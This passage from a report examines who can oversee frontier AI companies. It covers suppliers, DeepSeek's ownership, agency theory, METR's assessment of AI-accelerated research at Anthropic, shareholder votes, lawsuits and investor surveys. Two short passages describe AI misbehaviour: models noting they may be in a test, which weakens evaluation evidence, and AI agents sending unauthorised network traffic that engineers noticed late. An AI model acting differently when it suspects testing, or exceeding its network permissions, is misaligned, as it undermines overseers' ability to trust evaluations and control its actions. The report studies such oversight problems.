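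A supplier can also depend on the lab it supplies. Anthropic rents compute from SpaceX, whose xAI models compete with its own, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Three months of payments would equal about 80% of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Musk could hurt Anthropic by cutting off its compute, but SpaceX would lose one of its largest sources of income. A lab is also harder to pressure if it has several suppliers.

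A supplier can also have a board seat. Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director, founded Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to a subsidiary of xAI. The three leases total about $20.2 billion over their full terms, and xAI's parent paid $1.9 billion of that in the first four months of 2026. Gracias also has 503 million SpaceX shares but less than 1% of the votes, too few to block any decision by Musk. Through the leases he earns a steady income from xAI's growth, and as a director he takes part in the board's discussions of it.

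There is no public evidence that a supplier has used its contracts to push an AI company to release or withhold a model, and Zinner warns against assuming that any has. Such pressure would be hard to see from outside because it could come in a phone call about a delivery date. In principle, a supplier could also use this power for safety by refusing capacity to a customer that took reckless risks. A refusal would take effect faster than any shareholder vote, but the supplier would lose the sale.

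### DeepSeek and the line between finance and technology

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund, turned its AI research group into a separate company in 2023. On paper, he was an investment manager who owned and ran a frontier AI company.

Liang comes from finance but has the technical knowledge to interpret test results. He studied electronic and communication engineering at Zhejiang University, and his name is on DeepSeek's research papers. High-Flyer had bought thousands of advanced chips for its own models before American export controls cut off supply. Picking shares by computer requires large datasets, fast hardware and people who can train neural networks, so the fund already had much of what a language-model developer needs. Under the coding rule used for the American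 boards, Liang might count as a financier because of his years at the fund, but he clearly knows more about AI than most of the people counted as engineers.

"Financial" and "technical" owners overlap, and an owner's industry is a poor guide to what they understand. For example, a founder with a computing degree may not have examined a model's test results for years, and may hold most of his wealth in shares of the company that makes it.

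Distinguishing owners by what they are free to do is still useful. High-Flyer's clients did not become owners of DeepSeek, and Liang, unlike the manager of a venture fund, could spend High-Flyer's own profits on research without promising anyone a quick return. He held about 84% of DeepSeek in 2024, which made him much more like a founder such as Zuckerberg than like a pension fund, although outside investment could have reduced his stake since then.

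Liang passes two of the tests from the start of the report, since he knows enough to understand a warning and has the power to act on it. His incentives are harder to judge, and nobody at DeepSeek can overrule him if he makes a bad decision. DeepSeek has also published the weights of its main models (the numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download, and even an owner who understands the technology well cannot take back the copies people have made.

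## How much can investors and directors know about the technology?

Liang can read DeepSeek's test results himself, but most owners and directors of AI companies depend on what staff tell them. The *information gap* is the difference between what engineers know about a model and what investors or directors can learn and understand. Directors can usually ask for any company document, but they may lack the training or time to judge it. Investors in a listed company cannot get most of these documents.

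### Why owners leave decisions to others

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied this problem in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They began with a manager who owns her whole company and so loses a dollar whenever she spends a dollar of its money on a nicer office. Once she sells 90% of the shares, she loses only ten cents of each dollar spent this way, and the other owners lose the rest. By the same logic, Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of Meta, bears about 13 cents of each dollar the company wastes.

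Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses *agency costs*. Owners spend money on watching managers, managers spend money on reassuring owners, and managers still make some bad decisions. When an AI company publishes a safety framework or invites outside evaluators, it is partly spending money to reassure people. However, agency costs include only what owners lose. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's losses count only if the company has to pay for them.

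Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked why companies succeed when their owners know little about the business. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out and checking the results. They argued that when many specialists each hold part of the relevant knowledge, those specialists should propose decisions and carry them out, while other people approve and check them, so that nobody approves their own work. Shareholders can then bear the financial risk without understanding the business in detail. This is probably the best theoretical case for finance-oriented owners, because it implies that a pension fund does not need to understand an AI model if competent people with no stake in the company's proposals check them.

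OpenAI and Anthropic only partly meet that condition, because each company's chief executive leads model development and also has a decisive say in whether the models are safe enough to release. Even if every report to the board is honest, the people who write the reports strongly influence its decisions.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model, an overseer has the right to decide and a subordinate looks for projects. In an AI company, these could be the board and the engineers.

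In the model, several possible projects look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would turn out badly, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero.

1. The overseer and the engineer both investigate. She succeeds with probability E and he succeeds with probability e. Whoever succeeds learns exactly what every project would pay, and whoever fails learns nothing.
2. If the overseer succeeds, she picks her favourite project, which pays her B, whatever the engineer recommends.
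3. If only the engineer succeeds, he recommends his own favourite, which pays her on average a fraction a of B. She approves it, because choosing blindly would probably be worse.
4. If both fail, nothing happens.

The overseer's expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eaB, minus the cost of her own checking. The first term covers cases where she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers cases where she relies on the engineer.

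Suppose B is 100 and a is 0.6, so the engineer's favourite project is worth 60 to her. The table gives the results for three combinations of E and e, before subtracting the cost of checking.

| | E | e | Overseer chooses | Engineer's recommendation decides | Nothing happens | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light checking | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 58.6 |
| Closer checking | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 77 |
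| Closer checking, less effort by the engineer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 68 |

When the overseer checks lightly, she has all the formal authority, but the engineer makes the decision 81% of the time. She approves his recommendation because that is her best choice given what she knows.

Closer checking raises her payoff, but it can also discourage the engineer from investigating. His research changes the outcome only when she has failed to learn the answer herself, which happens 90% of the time under light checking and 50% under closer checking, so he has less reason to do it. If his success rate falls to 0.6, she gains 9.4 points from closer checking instead of 18.4. If the burden of the extra checking exceeds 9.4 points, she would be better off checking lightly.

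Closer oversight doesn't always discourage initiative. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like and closer monitoring simply makes people behave better. An AI company needs both kinds of oversight. Verifying that staff ran the required tests before a release is unlikely to discourage good work, but staff might make fewer suggestions if the board keeps overruling them on which new dangers to investigate.

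Overloaded or hurried overseers also lose real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. A director who first hears about a model in the week of its release is in much the same position. OpenAI's evidence in August about Astra's cyber capabilities, for example, was only days old, so even an expert director would have had little time to study it.

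Staff may also have reasons to withhold information from a board. In one version of the model, the engineer can give the overseer information that makes her own investigation easier. This benefits him only if her favourite project would give him, on average, more than a fraction e of what his own favourite would, or more than 90% if e is 0.9. Engineers who already know a lot, and whose aims differ from the board's, therefore have the least reason to brief it well.

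### Where AI breaks the model's assumptions

The overseer in the model approves projects she cannot check because, on average, the engineer's favourite does her no harm. A dangerous AI system, however, could do a great deal of harm. Suppose one in ten of the engineer's confident recommendations is wrong and the other nine bring her 60 each, or 540 in total. If the harm to her from the wrong one exceeds 540, she would do better to refuse every project she cannot check, even though she would lose many good ones. That threshold is less than six times the payoff from her own favourite project, and the damage from a serious AI accident could be far larger.

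Much of the damage a release could cause would fall on people other than the company's shareholders. A shareholder cannot lose more than her shares are worth, so she might sensibly approve a release that the public would want her to refuse. Better information would not fix this, because she could understand the risk perfectly and still bear only a small part of it.

A less drastic policy is to refuse a project until the engineer shows evidence that rules out the harmful options. Aghion and Tirole show that this can work even if the overseer has learned nothing herself, provided the information is *hard*, meaning she can verify it once she sees it. Much of the evidence about AI models is *soft* to a director. She can confirm that a model scored 40% on a biology test, but not whether the test was good or whether a skilled attacker could get a higher score.

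The basic model also assumes that the engineer does not respond to money, but many AI staff own shares. Aghion and Tirole note that giving a subordinate part of the profit brings his choices closer to the overseer's. In an AI company, that would make engineers more useful to shareholders but not necessarily more cautious, since shareholders also profit when a release goes ahead on time.

Overseers sometimes let subordinates act first and intervene only if something goes badly wrong. Anthropic's process resembles this, since its board normally hears about risk decisions after executives have made them. This saves directors' time and suits decisions that a company can reverse, but it works less well once the company has published a model's weights or used one model to help build the next.

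The assumption that a successful investigation reveals everything may be the one that fits AI worst. Engineers at AI companies have only partial evidence and interpret it in different ways, as do outside experts. The recent dispute over how fast Anthropic is improving its models is a good example.

### From test results to a prospectus

AI companies use their own models to do research, which helps them build better models sooner. If this greatly speeds up progress, everyone who checks the models has less time to do it. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold for this acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI, rather than extra computing power, must also be a plausible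 cause.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic with much better access than outsiders normally get. The table compares what different readers could learn about the same question over about three months.

| Document | Main readers | Was progress twice as fast? |
|---|---|---|
| Private risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic staff and METR | Best estimate just under 2, but "plausible" that the true figure was higher |
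| Public risk report, August | Anyone | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| First amended securities filing, early November | Investors | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | Anyone | Probably about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anyone | This model had not met the threshold, but the assessment was "uncertain" |
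| Second amended filing, 10 November | Investors | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected |

#### Raw results and risk reports

Some information is lost when staff summarise their results. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the models, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample and the way the questions were framed. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

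Readers could not easily find such problems themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the February report relied substantially on tests, monitoring and survey data that Anthropic had not published.

More information was lost between the private and public versions of the August report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than two" was literally true on that measure, but the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 difference, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

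In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models available on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, which it thought those models could plausibly have crossed already. Readers of Anthropic's public report would have had little reason to suspect this.

#### Board papers

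Board papers are private, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic's directors are told about this uncertainty. A full copy of the private risk report would give the directors much more information than the public has, but it would not let them check the evidence behind it.

A review by three METR researchers gives some idea of the limits on what investors and directors can know. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. A director with the same document would usually have less training than they did and many other papers to read before the meeting.

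#### METR's assessment and the redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the best public evidence about the speed-up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It relied partly on a score that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

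METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up at the time of the study. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that confidential details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Investors might have found that check especially useful, since it would have shown how much the company was spending on safety.

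Anthropic had given a similar reason for secrecy earlier in the year, when it argued that human researchers rather than AI had caused a sudden improvement in its Mythos Preview model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a newsletter article, quotes the company as calling its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence and "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

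Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That reason is plausible. Disclosing such details only to shareholders would also be awkward, because Google owns about 13% of Anthropic and builds competing models, and a listed company cannot tell all its shareholders something without making it public. Directors can receive secrets in confidence, but ordinary investors would still lack some of the information however much they learned about machine learning.

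#### The securities filings

A company that sells shares to the public must warn buyers about important risks, so its filings should narrow the gap. But they are much more precise about money than about safety. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment to Anthropic's filing gave third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. By contrast, investors learned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the safety threshold.

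About a week later, Anthropic announced in its second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in existing models. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, a public report on the model's tests, was dated a day earlier and concluded that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the system card covered a single model and the filing covered the company's future research. An investor who read only one of the documents could easily have misunderstood Anthropic's position.

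Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the relevant parts of the original October filing and found that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly and treated controlling its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Mowshowitz has long argued that AI is extremely dangerous, so another reader might be less critical. He also noted that Anthropic described automating AI research as central to its business and warned that rivals would beat it if it failed to do so. Investors learned why the company wanted faster research before they learned that it had crossed its own warning line.

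### What an outsider can work out

A skilled reader can still learn a lot from public documents. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, compared the published findings with Anthropic's policy. On 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced to investors that it had crossed the threshold, she concluded that it had already done so. A pension fund could hire someone to do the same kind of reading, at a very low cost compared with a large stake in Anthropic.

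A director would have to be careful with figures on AI progress, because figures that measure different things can seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimates that the models themselves are improving about twice as fast.

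Cotra explains how they can fit together. AI improves because researchers find better methods and because the company uses more computing power to train models. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, so speeding up the researchers speeds up only part of the process. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Under simple economic assumptions, she estimates that researchers would need to be perhaps ten times as productive to keep overall progress at twice its old rate, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

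Specialists can disagree about such inferences even when they start from the same number. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold increase in code to argue that AI coding tools had more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher achieved. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Only Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion.

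Public evidence also arrives late. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models made that explanation much less convincing. Investors who judge a company by its products are seeing the results of decisions that staff made some time ago.

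Investors also cannot learn much from the share price. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would delay an important stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Buyers may have approved of the caution, concluded that waiting would not hurt a company with such powerful models, or reacted to something else.

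### What the engineers do not know

The people closest to the evidence are often unsure what it means. METR reported that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about them. METR's team did not unanimously agree that progress had about doubled, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

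Testing a single model can be just as hard. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks but could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. It concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so through testing alone. Its preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied heavily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, although METR (2026) also ran a few tests of its own. A director who asks for an outside opinion may therefore get one based largely on the company's data.

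Models also sometimes write that they may be in a test. When a model suspects this, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Staff can also have the right data and miss its importance. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A board that had asked in June whether anything serious was wrong might have received an honest but mistaken answer.

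Replacing financiers with engineers would close only part of the information gap. An engineer on the board would be better at telling a strong test from a weak one and at noticing when a colleague was overconfident, but she would still face results that no one fully understands.

Some mistakes also take little technical knowledge to catch. Anyone who compared the survey responses behind Anthropic's February report with the summary could have seen that a missing answer had become a "no". An accountant might be especially likely to notice, but only if she had the responses as well as the summary.

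## What can shareholders do about safety?

A shareholder who thinks an AI company is taking too much risk can vote on directors, put a proposal to the other shareholders, talk to management in private, use any rights in her investment contract, sue, or sell her shares. She cannot order the company to hold back a model.

| Tool | Technical knowledge it needs | What remains when a founder controls the votes |
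|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Enough to recognise a candidate who understands AI | A visible protest |
| Shareholder proposals | Enough to ask for something specific and useful | A public count of outside support |
| Private engagement | Little to ask a question, much more to judge the answer | Persuasion |
| Contract rights | Enough to write terms a court could enforce | Everything the contract grants |
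| Lawsuits | Little to show that a board had no oversight, more to show that it ignored a warning | Most of it, since courts do not count votes |
| Selling | Little | All of it, though a founder can ignore the share price |

### Electing directors

Large investors could use their votes to put more technical expertise on boards, but recent results give little sign that they do. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, the two directors with the strongest scientific backgrounds, John Hennessy and Frances Arnold, received the least support of the ten nominees, at 85.0% and 89.9%. Marty Chávez, a former Goldman Sachs executive, received the most, at 98.9%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of company filings, estimates that without the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, Hennessy would have received 53.8% and Arnold 69.0%.

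Hennessy chairs the governance committee and Arnold sits on it, and shareholders who dislike a company's share structure often vote against that committee's members. The investors probably had nothing against scientists, but whatever their reasons, they voted against the directors best able to question an engineer.

Meta's outside shareholders may have rejected a director, John Elkann, who had missed more than a quarter of his meetings in 2025. He received 82.7% of the vote and kept his seat, but the blogger corpgov estimates in *Meta AGM Results* that he would have received 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes.

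Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its investors could remove directors. But in December 2025 every board nominee won at least 91% of the vote, according to Microsoft (2025).

### The rules on shareholder proposals

A federal rule, Rule 14a-8, requires listed American companies to print certain shareholder proposals in the papers they send out before annual meetings. Shareholders can submit a proposal if they have owned $2,000 of shares for three years or $25,000 for one year. Nearly all proposals are requests, which the board may decline even if they win a majority. Companies can leave out proposals about ordinary business, which might well include a request to delay a particular model.

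Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, whether they would object. The staff largely stopped answering for the 2026 season. Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) reports that shareholders submitted about 789 proposals, down from 951, and that only about 7% of those that reached a vote won a majority, half the previous year's share.

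The change seems to have mattered at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed on five, and four of the others went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote.

The SEC may soon rescind the rule itself. Its September 2026 draft, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own governing documents. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 anyway (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026), but other companies might not do the same. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, already allows companies to restrict who can submit proposals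 or sue on the company's behalf (Alliance Advisors, *2026 U.S. Post Season Report*, 2026).

### How shareholders voted on AI

No shareholder proposal on AI came close to passing at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft between 2024 and 2026. The table lists some of the main ones. The last column gives estimated support excluding Class B shares at Alphabet and Zuckerberg's shares at Meta.

| Company and meeting | Request | Support | Without founders' shares |
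|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 13.4% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks | 26.3% | No controlling founder |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | No controlling founder |
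| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The estimates come from subtracting all Class B votes from the votes against a proposal. Alphabet's data proposal, for example, received 1.51 billion votes in favour and 10.81 billion against. Class B shares carry 8.36 billion votes, so subtracting them leaves 2.45 billion against. Counting a small number of abstentions, support among the remaining votes comes to 37.6%. This is the highest figure the published totals allow, because the method assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board.

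Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Much of the latest fall is probably due to a change in the mix of proposals. Support for the data proposal barely changed at Alphabet (12.3% in 2025) and rose slightly at Meta (from 9.9%), while a new proposal at Amazon for a workers' council on AI received 0.001%. Microsoft's shareholders also rejected three proposals on AI risks in 2024, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*.

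Founders' votes explain only part of these defeats, because most of the other votes also went against every AI proposal in the table. The founders did decide the outcome of a different proposal, to give each share one vote. It received 31.1% of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5% at Meta, but would have received an estimated 95.9% and 85.2% without the founders' shares.

None of the proposals in the table addressed who can stop a dangerous model or whether its tests were good enough. The proposal about Alphabet's audit committee came closest, and investors had sensible reasons to reject it. Audit committees already have a lot to do, and Alphabet had set up its Risk and Compliance Committee a few months earlier, although that committee met only once in 2025. The votes are better evidence of what investors think of particular proposals than of how much they care about catastrophic risk.

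Many investors also rely on voting advisers. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) reports that voting results differed sharply depending on what ISS, another large adviser, had recommended. If ISS or Glass Lewis hired people who could judge a safety framework, hundreds of funds could benefit from their knowledge.

### Private engagement

Large investors can usually get a meeting with a company, and a founder may listen to them even if he could easily outvote them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is among the clearest about what it wants from AI companies. In 2023 it asked boards to take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and asked companies to be transparent about their systems and manage the risks. It also supported the 2024 proposal at Apple. BlackRock and Vanguard have more general voting policies. They leave strategy to management, expect boards to oversee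 important risks and consider most shareholder proposals case by case.

These policies mostly concern process. An asset manager who knows nothing about machine learning can check whether a board has made a committee responsible for AI, but the committee's existence is weak evidence that its members would recognise a bad test.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose questions that a generalist investor could ask, and whose answers that investor could partly check. The questions are who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A good answer would contain a named person, a date, a number, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. Investors would then publish which companies had answered and vote accordingly. Three of the authors work on tools for this kind of review,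 so they have an interest in the idea, but a pension fund could start asking these questions next week.

Legal risk makes the largest asset managers cautious. An investor with more than 5% of a company's voting shares can use a short disclosure form only if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. In February 2025 SEC staff said that an investor might no longer qualify if it presses management for specific changes, for example by making its support for directors conditional on them. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say.

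Smaller investors can speak more freely but have less influence. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a religious order and 55 other shareholders have again asked Microsoft to report on whether customers use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Together, these shareholders own more than $300 million of shares, a tiny part of the company. Microsoft's shareholders will vote on the request on 8 December 2026.

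### Early investors' contracts

Venture funds often negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders lack. These can include a board seat, regular financial reports, and vetoes over a sale of the company, a new class of shares or a change to the charter. These rights don't require a majority, so they are among the few tools that work just as well when a founder controls the votes.

The contractual rights that investors negotiate usually protect their money, but an early investor could also ask for copies of every safety report, or for a promise not to release a model before an outside evaluator has tested it. She would need technical advice to write a promise that the company could not satisfy with an easy test. She would also need bargaining power, which investors tend to lose when several of them are competing to fund the same company. Most of these rights end when a company lists its shares.

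### Suing the directors

Directors of Delaware companies have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 court decision. Shareholders can sue if the board made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important problems, or if it had one and knowingly ignored its warnings. These cases are *derivative suits*, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

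*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received several warnings, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report such problems. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was critical to a company that made only ice cream. The Court of Chancery later applied similar reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing.

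Model safety is arguably as central to an AI company as clean factories are to an ice cream maker such as Blue Bell. But a board can meet much of its duty to oversee safety by setting up a committee, receiving reports and recording its discussions, and OpenAI's directors already do more than Blue Bell's did. Courts look for an honest effort to oversee the company and do not judge the quality of the tests in the reports, so directors who were diligent but misled would probably win if shareholders sued.

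The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win. There are several reasons:

- Shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that directors were careless.
- They must usually persuade the court that the board could not judge the claim fairly itself.
- They need specific facts before they can demand most of the company's documents. Since 2025, Delaware has generally limited early requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers, which may not include an engineer's worried email.
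- Most successful claims involve broken laws. In 2009 the Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors responsible for failing to see how risky their mortgage investments were. The release of a dangerous but legal model could look more like Citigroup's case than Blue Bell's.

Investors can also sue a company for misleading them, and many more do. In June 2026 they accused Microsoft of exaggerating the success of its Copilot assistant and the benefits of its partnership with OpenAI (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*). Shareholders could bring a similar case over false statements about safety tests. Such lawsuits would encourage honesty, but they would do little to deter a company from pursuing a reckless plan that it described accurately.

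Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue over whether its directors met their balancing duty, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, so listing opens these suits to many more investors.

Winning would still be difficult. The law treats directors as having met the duty if they made an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could have approved. Directors are also usually protected from paying damages, so the most a shareholder could hope for would be a court order. She would probably need expert witnesses to show that no person of sound judgment could have approved a release, because the directors would have experts too.

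### Selling

Selling shares requires the least knowledge of any option shareholders have, but it is often the least effective. The buyer may care less about safety than the seller did, and the company loses no money when its existing shares change hands. Index funds generally cannot sell a company's shares while it remains in their index.

Refusing to buy new shares does more, because it can deprive a company of money it planned to spend on training. It works best against a company that still needs outside capital. A widespread loss of confidence would also reduce the value of employees' shares, which might worry a chief executive who is trying to keep researchers. But many investors would have to refuse, and so far AI companies have had little trouble replacing those who do.

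### Do investors care less about safety than managers?

Critics of financial ownership often assume that managers want to be careful and investors push them to hurry. Just Capital has compared the two groups' views in three surveys, asking what share of AI spending should go to safety. The 2026 surveys left out infrastructure spending.

| Interviews | Investors who wanted more than 5% | Members of the public who wanted more than 5% | Executives |
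|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 57% | Most | More likely to plan 1–5% than any other share |
| January 2026 | 49% | 59% | 66% favoured up to 5% |
| April 2026 | 56% | 59% | 54% favoured up to 5% |

Just Capital's *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025) reported the first results. Investors' views moved closer to those of executives in its *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), where 51% favoured spending no more than 5%. They moved back in its *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026).

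Each survey included only about 100 investors and 100 executives. Chance alone could produce a gap of around 14 percentage points between groups of that size, so the April difference proves little by itself. The more persuasive evidence is that investors wanted more than executives in all three surveys. However, the first group of investors came from a single conference, while a research company recruited the later groups, so changes between surveys are hard to interpret.

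Other answers were mixed. In the first survey, 62% of investors and 46% of executives were highly concerned about AI safety and security, but in January the figures were 50% and 52%. When Just Capital asked people to rank specific dangers, 21% of executives and 12% of investors put loss of control over AI in their top two, so executives may worry more than investors about the kind of accident that AI safety researchers fear most.

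The executives worked at organisations with 500 or more employees, most of which presumably use AI rather than build it. For a hospital or a bank, "AI safety" may mostly mean protecting patients' or customers' data. The surveys do not show what the head of a frontier AI company would spend, or whether 5% of a training budget would be enough.

Investors can also tell a pollster that companies should spend more without giving anything up. The same investors were not asked to accept lower profits, and in April 46% of them ranked returns to shareholders among their top three uses for AI profits. Their voting records would be better evidence, but the ballots so far have barely addressed dangerous models. The available evidence gives no good reason to think investors care less than managers do, though it gives better reason to think they rarely act on their concern.

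### Owners of the whole economy

A large index fund holds shares in nearly every big listed company, including the banks, hospital chains and insurers that use AI models. This broad ownership is the basis of the best argument that investors *should* care about safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a faulty model could repeat a mistake a million times before anyone noticed, and that a fund which owns the whole market cannot hedge against this.

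Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, and one of them is deciding whether to release an AI model. The release would add $100 billion to the developer's value but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other listed companies $20 trillion. The fund would gain $5 billion from the release and expect to lose $10 billion elsewhere (5% of 1% of $20 trillion), so it should want the developer to wait. Someone who owned only the developer's shares would want it to go ahead. The fund also has less reason to care which AI company wins the race, since it owns shares in all the listed competitors.

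However, this argument depends on the 1% estimate. Diversification gives investors a reason to want an accurate estimate, but it doesn't help them make one, and even the engineers who built the model may disagree by a factor of ten. If the chance were 0.1%, the fund would expect to lose $1 billion and should support the release.

The fund's managers also receive very little of the benefit. If they charge 0.05% a year, protecting $5 billion of their clients' money earns them $2.5 million a year in fees. That would pay for a few specialists, but rival funds that own the same companies would benefit just as much without hiring anyone. Norway's fund has a stronger incentive because it manages the country's own savings and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In the example, it would be $1.5 billion better off if the developer waited.

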